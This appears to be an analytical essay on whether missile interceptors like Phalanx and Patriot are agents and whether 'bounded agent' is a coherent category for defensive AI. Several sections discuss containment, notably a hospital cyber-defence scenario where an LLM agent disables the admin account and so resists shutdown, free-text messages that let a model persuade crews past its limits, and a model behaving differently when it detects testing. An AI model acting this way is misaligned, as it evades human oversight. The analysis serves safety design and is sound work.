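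Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) prefer a profile of four dimensions to a single score. The dimensions are autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). An interceptor in automatic mode has high efficacy, since it can destroy an aircraft in seconds, and considerable autonomy while switched on, but its goals are simple and its generality is almost nil. A chatbot with no access to other software has nearly the reverse profile, since it can discuss anything but do very little. Keeping the dimensions separate is useful because an average might give the two systems the same score.

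### Two stricter proposals

Bent thinks the word "agent" is now used so loosely that researchers can't compare their results, and proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must have a representation of its environment that persists between interactions and influences its decisions. It must also behave in a goal-directed way, which Bent takes to mean adapting its goals to the environment and pursuing them through multi-step planning. Systems that meet all three requirements then get a rating on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

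Phalanx has a lasting effect on missiles, and its tracks represent its surroundings from one radar sweep to the next. It appears to fail the goal requirement as worded, because its goal is fixed and nobody has shown that it plans. But Bent counts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, even though its only objective is cleaning and its multi-step strategies are things like navigating and returning to recharge. Phalanx searches, tracks, fires, checks whether the target is destroyed and moves to the next one. That looks just as much like a multi-step strategy, so if the vacuum meets the requirement, Phalanx seems to meet it too.

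Learning causes a similar problem. Bent excludes static expert systems, older programs that apply hand-written rules, partly because they don't learn. But the vacuum doesn't learn either, and learning isn't one of the three requirements. An interceptor with hand-written rules resembles the expert system in how it decides and the vacuum in how it moves about the world, so Bent's examples point to opposite conclusions about it. Even meeting the requirements wouldn't show that an interceptor acts intentionally, because Bent deliberately speaks of "agenticness" and leaves aside that philosophical sense of agency.

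Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets a different minimum. This is a theoretical paper from a company, Wyrde AI, and it reports no experiments. An agent needs five elements, and lacking any one of them disqualifies it:

- standing intent, a commitment that lasts
- situated perception
- significance appraisal, a judgement of how much the situation matters
- constrained selection, a choice among permitted behaviours
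- feedback with revision

Whether the system has a mandate is a separate question. A mandate is a record of what somebody has authorised the system to do, and that person can revoke it. A thermostat has one, because whoever sets it to 20 degrees gives it a task and can change that task at will. But it lacks significance appraisal, since it only compares a reading with a threshold. Ferreira therefore calls it a "delegated system", something that acts under a mandate without being an agent.

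Whether Phalanx belongs with the thermostat depends on appraisal, which has two conditions. The system must use something it has stored as well as its current input, and it must weigh how much the situation matters instead of testing a fixed rule. Phalanx plausibly meets the first condition with its tracks. Its tests for a threat are fixed rules, which fail the second condition, but its ranking of several threats might pass if it weighs one danger against another. That depends on the same unpublished logic that left its planning horizon uncertain. Ferreira says that a report on such a borderline case should give both placements, which for Phalanx would be "delegated system" if the ranking is another fixed rule and possibly "delegated agent" if it isn't.

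Ferreira accepts that a system which acts only when told can still be an agent, so whether Patriot is in semi-automatic or automatic mode doesn't affect whether it counts as one. He would not call it "autonomous" even in automatic mode, because the army keeps the authority to revoke its task. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, classifies Patriot in automatic mode as autonomous.

His vocabulary helps describe the F/A-18 shootdown. He calls behaviour "commanded" if it serves an instruction, and "proactive" if the system starts it after appraising the situation. If a fixed trigger determines in advance whether, when and how the system responds, he calls the behaviour "triggered" instead. The tactical director gave no order to shoot, so the launch wasn't commanded. If the computer was applying fixed rules, the launch was triggered rather than proactive.

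### Scoring the systems

The table below scores five cases on features that recur in these lists. Scores run from 0 (none or almost none) through 1 (slight) and 2 (considerable) to 3 (extensive). They are judgements based on public descriptions, and "0 or 1" means those descriptions don't settle which score applies. The last row is for a language-model agent, a program in which a model like those behind chatbots uses other software to work through a task.

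| System | Planning | Self-model | Action space | Goal flexibility | Independence from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0: compares a reading with a threshold | 0: represents only the room | 0: on or off | 0: holds one temperature until someone resets it | 3: runs for months with nobody approving anything |
| Phalanx, automatic | 0 or 1: predicts paths, but its rules for ranking threats are not public | 1: stores where its own ship is and how far its aim is off | 1: points, fires, holds fire, changes target | 1: changes target but never task | 2: fires without approval, but sailors choose the mode, reload it and can stop it |
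| Patriot, semi-automatic | 0 or 1: ranks many tracks, but public accounts don't show that it compares outcomes | 1: registers which launchers are ready | 1: searches, challenges aircraft, recommends, guides a missile in flight | 1: handles several classes of target but only to intercept them | 1: finds and classifies by itself, but a soldier approves each launch |
| Patriot, automatic | 0 or 1: uses the same ranking | 1: registers the same launcher states | 1: adds launching to the same short list | 1: has the same single task | 2: launches unless the crew stops it |
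| Language-model agent | 3: makes multi-step plans and revises them when a step fails | 2: can keep track of its progress, tools and failures, though not always correctly | 3: can write and run new programs, within its permissions | 2: takes on almost any task that someone describes, but seldom starts one unasked | 2: works for long stretches once someone sets a task |

Adding up the columns would be misleading, because the thermostat scores highest for independence. A thermostat can do so little that nobody supervises it closely. Independence from humans matters when a system also has a large action space or can do great damage, but by itself it is not a sign of agency.

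The language-model agent scored here is a typical coding agent of the kind Ferreira describes. It acts, checks the result, revises and continues until it finishes, gets stuck or is stopped. Ferreira classes it as a delegated agent that only partly meets the criterion of significance appraisal, because it mostly weighs risks just before consequential steps. It can respond to a doubtful instruction by testing first, doing less or asking. Patriot's computer had none of these options when the director brought the launchers to ready.

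### Does an interceptor plan?

Predicting a flight path isn't planning, but dividing interceptor missiles among several threats can be.

Suppose one missile is heading for an air base and another for a supply depot. Losing the base would cost 10 on some scale and losing the depot would cost 4. The battery has three interceptor missiles left, each with a 70 per cent chance of hitting. If it sends n of them to protect something worth v, the expected loss there is v × 0.3ⁿ. The sensible ways of firing all three at once compare as follows:

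- three for the base, none for the depot: 0.27 + 4 = 4.27
- two for the base, one for the depot: 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1
- one for the base, two for the depot: 3 + 0.36 = 3.36

A computer that calculates these figures and picks the second option has compared the consequences of different actions. That is planning by the definition used here, although the computer plans only as far ahead as the missiles' flight lasts.

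If there is time, the system can do better by firing one interceptor missile at each threat, checking the results and then firing the third at a survivor. Only the base's attacker survives 21 per cent of the time, leaving an expected loss of 3 after the last shot. Only the depot's attacker survives another 21 per cent of the time, leaving 1.2. Both survive 9 per cent of the time, and the last shot should then protect the base, leaving 3 + 4 = 7. The total expected loss is 0.63 + 0.25 + 0.63, or about 1.5. A system that found this approach itself would be planning a sequence in which the second move depends on what it learns after the first, a modest version of the planning on Ngo's list.

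As with the heating controller, an engineer could have done the calculation years ago and written the rule "fire one at each, then re-engage". A system following that rule would behave differently from one that does the calculation itself only if something changed, such as a new interceptor missile that hit only 30 per cent of the time. Public accounts of Phalanx and Patriot don't show which method they use, so we can't rule out that they plan. It is safer to say that their job doesn't require plans longer than an engagement or two. Officers currently do the long-range planning, such as deciding whether to save interceptor missiles for an attack next week.

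### Does it have a model of itself?

An ammunition counter represents a fact about the gun, but a self-model must also help determine the gun's actions. A counter that only lights a lamp when sailors need to reload doesn't meet this requirement. The count would be part of a minimal self-model if the gun held its fire at long range because it had 200 rounds left and two more missiles were coming. Public descriptions of Phalanx don't report that it does this.

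Phalanx measures everything from its own mount, so its position is always implicit in its measurements. But it can take these measurements without representing itself, just as a person can say "the shop is 200 metres ahead" without thinking about themselves.

Patriot comes closer. In 2003 the display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at the battery. To work that out, a computer has to treat the battery as an object in a particular place that another object might hit. This is a thin representation of itself as a thing in the world. It would be richer if the computer also represented the consequences of its own destruction, such as leaving the air base undefended, and gave itself priority for that reason. Again, an engineer could get the same result by writing the rule "protect the radar first".

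AI safety researchers worry about a system that resists its operators' attempts to switch it off because it reasons that it couldn't complete its task afterwards. To do this, an air-defense battery that ranked threats to itself would also need to represent the off switch as a threat and have some way to prevent a person from using it. Protecting its radar from missiles doesn't give it either of these abilities.

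A better self-model could also make an interceptor safer. Ferreira wants agents to monitor their own condition, including uncertainty and equipment failures, and to do less or ask for help when something is wrong. A Patriot computer that could represent the error in its own clock might have stopped the Scud at Dhahran. One with a record that radars close together can produce false tracks might have waited before firing a missile towards Lieutenant White.

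### Is its action space open?

An action space is open-ended when simple actions combine into new kinds of action, so counting actions is a bad way to tell whether a system has one. A computer keyboard has about a hundred keys, but someone can use it to write a program that nobody has thought of. Phalanx can point in infinitely many directions, and all it can do in any of them is shoot.

Bent makes a similar distinction between systems with a fixed set of actions, systems that choose flexibly from a wider set, and systems that compose new actions for unfamiliar problems. Phalanx and Patriot have fixed sets. A ship's defence system that can use guns, missiles, jamming and decoys has 15 possible combinations, which is a larger set but still a predefined one. When Ukrainian soldiers took a Patriot battery to the border and ambushed Russian aircraft, the soldiers came up with the new tactic,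 and the battery operated as usual.

Of the three missing features, interceptors most clearly lack this one. They could gain it without changes to the gun or the launchers, because a Patriot battery already exchanges information with other batteries and a headquarters. That link adds little as long as the battery's computer can send only fixed-format messages such as track reports. With software that could write its own messages, the battery could ask a headquarters to identify an aircraft or try to persuade an officer to permit it to fire.

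## Whether "bounded agent" is a coherent category for defensive AI

An engineer could give a Patriot battery much better software that plans further ahead than today's, without adding to its few actions or letting it write its own messages. The battery might then count as a bounded agent, meaning one that pursues a goal within fixed limits on its actions, targets, time or authority. The idea appeals to people who want AI to defend cities or computer networks, because it seems to offer an agent's skill without most of the danger.

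### Services in place of agents

Much of the interest in limited AI goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued against the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. He thought developers could provide the same abilities through a large collection of services, each performing a task for a client, such as translating a book or designing a chip. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could keep growing without any single system that did everything.

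In Drexler's words, services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". He thinks this removes the usual reason to fear intelligent machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that many final goals would lead a system to the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Drexler replies that this argument applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. If a program's only task is to translate one sentence, staying switched on afterwards does not help with that task, however intelligent the program is.

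A narrow goal can still be unbounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Similarly, the goal "give this ship the best possible chance of surviving" concerns only one ship but puts no limit on the means of protecting it.

Drexler gives defensive missiles as an example of a task where speed is a good reason to let computers control the action. He expects people to keep making strategic decisions, because they have more time for those and because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Armies already divide the work around interceptors roughly like this. But Drexler notes that a strategy can include very fast responses that people approved in advance. Switching a battery to automatic mode is this kind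 of advance approval, so human control of strategy doesn't ensure that a person considers each shot.

He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services could interact in ways that produce agent-like behaviour nobody intended. He also points out that the standard conditions for a rational agent are easy to meet, since even a system that never acts, or acts only once, meets them. He could therefore agree that Phalanx is an agent without finding that very informative.

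*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) treats these ideas as important but is sceptical of many of the conclusions. Four years later, in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought his model fitted events quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent.

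Part of Drexler's model is out of date. He expected developers to strip out abilities that a task didn't need, because extra abilities cost money, and he wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Today one language model can translate a letter and plan a driving route. Developers can still give such a model a narrow job, but they can no longer assume that it is unable to do anything else, so they have to limit what it can access and which actions it can take.

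### Tasks that end

A related proposal is to give an agent tasks it can finish. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* describes a task-directed AI as an advanced system that pursues a series of limited goals set by its user. The system may act on its own but settles for a good enough result. A commenter there objects that the name suggests something that can't act by itself, like Karnofsky's tools.

*Task goal* defines a task as a goal that a system can achieve as fully as possible within a limited space and time and with limited effort. There must also be no series of plans that score higher and higher by using more and more effort.

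Suppose a battery's interceptor missiles each have a 70 per cent chance of hitting. The chance of stopping an incoming missile with n of them is 1 − 0.3ⁿ:

- one: 70 per cent
- two: 91 per cent
- three: 97.3 per cent
- four: 99.2 per cent

If the goal is to maximize the chance of interception, firing another missile always helps, and once the launchers are empty the best plan is to get more missiles. A goal of at least 95 per cent is closer to a task, because three missiles are enough to reach it.

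However, firing all sixteen missiles on a launcher also meets the 95 per cent threshold, and nothing in the goal favours using fewer. *Soft optimizer* makes the general point that settling for "good enough" doesn't guarantee restraint. Designers can add a penalty for each missile fired. If stopping the attack is worth 10 points and each interceptor missile subtracts 1, then firing one scores 6, two scores 7.1 and three scores 6.7, so the battery fires two. But the penalties cover only what the designers thought of. If they forgot to include one for hitting an airliner, an airliner in the way doesn't change the score.

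Researchers who propose "mild optimization" want a system that doesn't search too hard for the best-scoring plan. In one example, an AI must paint a car pink with little effect on anything else. It should stop once the side effects are fairly small, rather than search through strange plans to reduce them in the twentieth decimal place. If the measure of side effects has a subtle flaw, a hard search is more likely to find a plan that exploits it. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* similarly calls for much more research on systems that don't maximise anything.

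The limit also has to apply to the system's components. *Task goal* mentions a component that improves memory efficiency "as far as possible", a goal that would be open-ended even if the system's overall goal were a task. In a battery, a component that kept trying to reduce tracking errors might request more and more radar time, including from neighbouring batteries.

### Limits of ability and limits that people impose

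"Bounded" in this sense is easy to confuse with the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality". Simon used that term for the fact that people can't work out the best choice in a complicated world, so they use a simplified picture of it and accept an option that seems good enough. This is a limit on computing power and doesn't restrict a person's goals or permissions. An incompetent burglar has very bounded rationality, but he isn't a bounded agent in the sense that matters for safety.

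Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, applies Simon's idea to weapons. He starts from David Kaber's framework, in which a system is autonomous only if it can keep functioning in its environment, do without help and govern itself. Kaber doesn't allow for degrees of autonomy. Phalanx and a similar gun called Goalkeeper meet the first two conditions in the settings they were built for. They fail the third because they can't learn or devise a strategy, so they count as automated under Kaber's framework. Schraagen prefers to relax the conditions and says such systems have bounded autonomy.

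He describes this as a shortfall, in which the system can cope with only a small part of the real world's variety. But he also uses the term for limits that people set before they switch a weapon on, which he calls "mission autonomy". The Patriot computer that mistook a descending Tornado for an anti-radiation missile had a severe limit of the first kind, which helped kill two men. Better software could remove that shortfall while leaving in place a rule against firing without approval.

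Schraagen concludes that every current weapon has bounded autonomy, including guided missiles and drones that circle while searching for a target. This suits him because he would rather discuss how people limit each weapon than sort weapons into kinds. But it means a buyer can't judge how safe a weapon is from the label "bounded".

He is also too confident in places. He argues that close-in guns carry little risk of wrongful harm because armed forces use them against objects, but the Yugiri's gun shot down an aircraft with two people in it. He expects testing to reveal any gap between what people intend a weapon to do and what it does. Testers did find that Patriot confused aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed the problem before the war.

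### What can be limited, and what enforces it

Design, surroundings or instructions can limit a defensive system. A limit is built in if someone would have to rebuild or reprogram the machine to remove it. It comes from the surroundings if something outside the machine, such as a locked door or a missing password, blocks the machine. If the limit is only an instruction, it fails as soon as the recipient doesn't follow it.

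| What is limited | Example from Phalanx or Patriot | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Phalanx can search, point, fire, hold fire and change target | Built in: the mount has no machinery for anything else |
| Targets | The computer rejects tracks outside certain speeds or classes | Built in, although operators can adjust some of the settings |
| Time | Phalanx runs out of ammunition after about 21 seconds of firing | Built in until sailors reload; how long the gun stays in automatic mode depends on instructions to the crew |
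| Place | Phalanx's bullets are effective to about 1.5 kilometres | Built in for the range; the ship's position determines what is within it |
| Learning | Neither system is known to rewrite its own rules | Apparently built in |
| Authority | A crew may need a headquarters' permission to fire | An instruction to the crew, unless the launchers are also on standby, which physically blocks a launch |

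Phalanx's limits on actions and range are very reliable because they hold whether or not the gun has identified its target correctly. A bullet slows down and falls either way. A limit on targets is harder to enforce because the machine must recognise what it is forbidden to hit. Engineers can't build "never fire at a friendly aircraft" into a gun that can't tell which aircraft are friendly. They can only build in a substitute, such as a minimum speed, which friendly aircraft may exceed. Most of the accidents with Phalanx and Patriot happened because a limit of this kind allowed the system to fire at something that should have been excluded.

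Authority was the weak point in the F/A-18 shootdown, because one routine order took the launchers off standby.

Software can have all these kinds of limits too. A program that can produce only five outputs has a built-in limit on its actions. A program that lacks a password is limited by its surroundings. A language-model agent's limit may be only a sentence in its instructions, such as "work only on this computer". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents acted outside their assigned tasks during testing in 2026.

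Barriers in a system's environment are stronger than instructions, but their strength depends on what the system can do. A locked door with its key on a hook beside it stops a vacuum cleaner but not a person who can use the key. Likewise, an agent that can write programs may get around a barrier that would hold a simpler system indefinitely.

### Does the interceptors' record count as evidence?

Interceptors seem to show that bounded agents can be safe. They have accidents, but nobody has reported one hoarding ammunition or resisting being switched off.

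If interceptors aren't agents, their record is no evidence about bounded agents. If they are agents only in the thin sense that a thermostat is, their simplicity may explain their good behaviour. A gun that can't represent its off switch won't try to protect it, however many limits its designers gave it. Every existing interceptor is both simple and tightly limited, so we can't tell from their record whether the simplicity or the limits prevented trouble.

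Landmines help to separate these explanations. A mine is simpler than any interceptor, yet it can kill a farmer decades after a war, because nothing limits when it works or whom it harms. Some mines have a fuse that stops working when its battery runs flat after a few weeks or months. These mines are as simple as the others but become much less dangerous after that. So simplicity alone doesn't make a device safe, and a limit can prevent deaths even if the device has no agency.

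That is good evidence about accidents but almost none about a system that deceives its operators or works around their controls, because neither a mine nor Phalanx could do those things even without limits. The interceptors' record can likewise show that a small magazine and a short range keep mistakes small, but not that these limits would restrain a machine trying to escape them.

Defenders of the category can reply that agency comes in degrees, and that built-in limits matter at every degree. This is their best reply, and it is clearly right about some limits. A 1,550-round magazine imposes the same limit whether a table of rules or a brilliant planner controls the trigger, as long as the planner can only aim and fire and so has no way to get more rounds.

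The reply is weaker if the planner has any other output, because a limit on one action protects people only if the system can't get the same result another way. If the planner can also send written messages to the crew, for example, it could give them a convincing reason to supply more ammunition. The magazine would still hold 1,550 rounds, but that would no longer limit how much the gun could fire in a day.

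Limits on a defence's actions, such as its range and ammunition, reduce the harm it can do by firing, but they can't prevent harm from its failure to fire. A planner that controlled only a trigger could still choose not to pull it, perhaps to save ammunition for an attack it expected later. Failing to fire can be the worst mistake a defence makes. In 1991 the Patriot battery at Dhahran did not fire at an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers.

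Greater ability can also make some limits more reliable. A system that identifies aircraft better will follow the rule "never fire at friendly aircraft" more reliably, provided it is trying to comply. The same ability may help it get past a barrier it is trying to cross. The reply therefore holds for limits that work regardless of the system's ability. For other limits, the effect of more agency depends on whether the system is trying to respect them.

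### Three defenders of one network

Computer networks are a better place than warships to study bounded agency, because designers can give the same job to systems with very different degrees of agency. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports on a NATO workshop whose participants expected future defences to need partly autonomous agents that patrol a friendly network and react far faster than a person can. The need for speed is also the reason for automating interceptors. The systems the paper describes range from agents that respond to particular events with preset actions to systems that plan and learn.

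Suppose a computer in a hospital's accounts department starts contacting dozens of other computers at three in the morning. Malicious software may be spreading from it, or somebody may have installed a new backup program the previous afternoon.

The simplest defender follows one rule: if a computer contacts more than 50 others in a minute, disconnect it for an hour. It does this whether or not the computer is part of an attack. An attacker who knows the rule can contact 49 computers a minute, or 2,940 an hour, without being disconnected. The defender's mistakes are easy to predict, and so is the most it can do to any one computer.

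Another defender chooses from five responses: keep watching, ask the user for a password, disconnect the computer, block an outside address or call a technician. It estimates the probability of an attack and compares the cost of each response. The costs below are invented.

| Response | Cost if it is an attack | Cost if it is harmless | Expected cost at 30 per cent | Expected cost at 60 per cent |
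|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | 100 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Disconnect the computer | 10 | 15 | 13.5 | 12 |
| Call a technician, who needs ten minutes | 40 | 1 | 12.7 | 24.4 |

Of these three, calling a technician is best at 30 per cent and disconnecting the computer is best at 60 per cent. The defender therefore plans, but only one move ahead. That makes it more of an agent than the blocking rule, though the worst it can do to one computer is about the same.

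It could still do a great deal of damage by repeating a minor action, because disconnecting every computer, one at a time, would close the hospital. Testers can study each of its five responses but not every sequence of them, since ten moves allow 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sequences. The hospital would need a limit on the total, such as three disconnections before a person has to approve another. It could also list the addresses of the intensive care computers and block the program from acting on them. This target limit is firmer than Patriot's, because the program only has to match an address, but it would fail if somebody moved a patient monitor to a new address and forgot to update the list.

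The last defender is a language-model agent that is allowed to run any command. Unlike the two simpler defenders, it could read the installation records, find that a technician had added a backup program at four in the afternoon, and leave the computer alone. In a real attack, it might also find out how the attacker got in and repair the flaw.

The same freedom lets it delete evidence or open the network to the outside by mistake. Suppose it finds signs that an attacker has stolen the administrator's password. Disabling the administrator's account would be a sensible response, but the staff might need that account to stop the agent. The agent would have made itself harder to switch off without representing its own survival. An instruction to "contain the attack" wouldn't clearly forbid this, and whoever wrote it might not have thought of the possibility.

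The hospital can have both good judgement and a short list of actions. It could let the language model read everything but connect it to a small separate program that accepts only the five responses and refuses a fourth disconnection. Drexler similarly argues that one can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge of the world. For systems that can kill, Kott and colleagues suggest physically separating the weapons from the part that learns, so that even a rogue agent couldn't reach them.

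Under this arrangement, the language model could no longer repair the flaw or restore lost files, which are good reasons to use one. The call to the technician is also a possible gap in the restrictions, because a model that can write the message freely can argue for actions that are not on its list. Limiting the message to a fixed code would close that gap, but the technician would learn much less about what is wrong.

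Kott and colleagues also suggest running several agents and letting them vote on the next action. If three agents each choose wrongly 5 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.7 per cent of the time. Three copies of one language model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be much smaller. Drexler expects groups of AI systems to check each other best when they differ in abilities, knowledge and roles.

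To address the dilemma directly, researchers could build defenders like these from a weak language model and a strong one, and test each with only the five responses and with free use of commands. They would run every version against the same simulated attacks and harmless events, and count the actions that went beyond the job. If the weak model stayed within its job even with free use of commands, its simplicity would be enough to explain why. If the strong model went beyond the job with free use of commands but not with the five responses, the limit on its responses would explain the difference. The result would be less convincing if the strong model could detect that the attacks were simulated, since it might behave differently in a real hospital.

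### When the category would be useful

An agent can be bounded without contradiction. A prisoner is an agent, and so is a chess player who keeps to the rules. But every agent has some limits, if only those of physics, so "bounded agent" means little until someone specifies the limits and what they are supposed to prevent.

To be called a "bounded agent", a system should qualify as an agent for reasons unrelated to its limits. Otherwise the term may just be a flattering name for a simple machine. The hospital's language model would plan, adapt and investigate whether or not it was limited to a short list of actions. Phalanx is a poor example because, on the public evidence, removing its limits would add little agency. It also matters whether the agent is a battery's computer or the battery and its crew, since a limit on the computer may not limit the battery and crew.

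The limit should hold even if the system plans much better than its designers expect. Short lists of outputs, withheld passwords and small magazines are therefore preferable to instructions. The limit should also cover every route to the harm, including messages to people, and cap the total as well as each action. The hospital's limit of three disconnections caps the total, which a list of permitted responses does not.

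Someone also has to check that the limit fits the place where the system will work. A weapon can satisfy the American exemption for local defence and still have targeting criteria that match friendly aircraft. A description of a bounded agent should therefore include its setting.

It also matters who can change the limits and whether they will know what they are changing. The hospital's small program would offer little protection if a tired technician could switch off its limit on disconnections with the same button that silences an alarm.

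The language model with five permitted responses comes closer to meeting these conditions than any known interceptor. Its agency doesn't depend on its limits, and engineers can test those limits separately by replacing the model with a stronger one. Interceptors are still useful examples of such limits, especially physical ones. A designer could learn from Phalanx how to reduce the damage from a mistake, but not whether the same limits can contain a system that plans.
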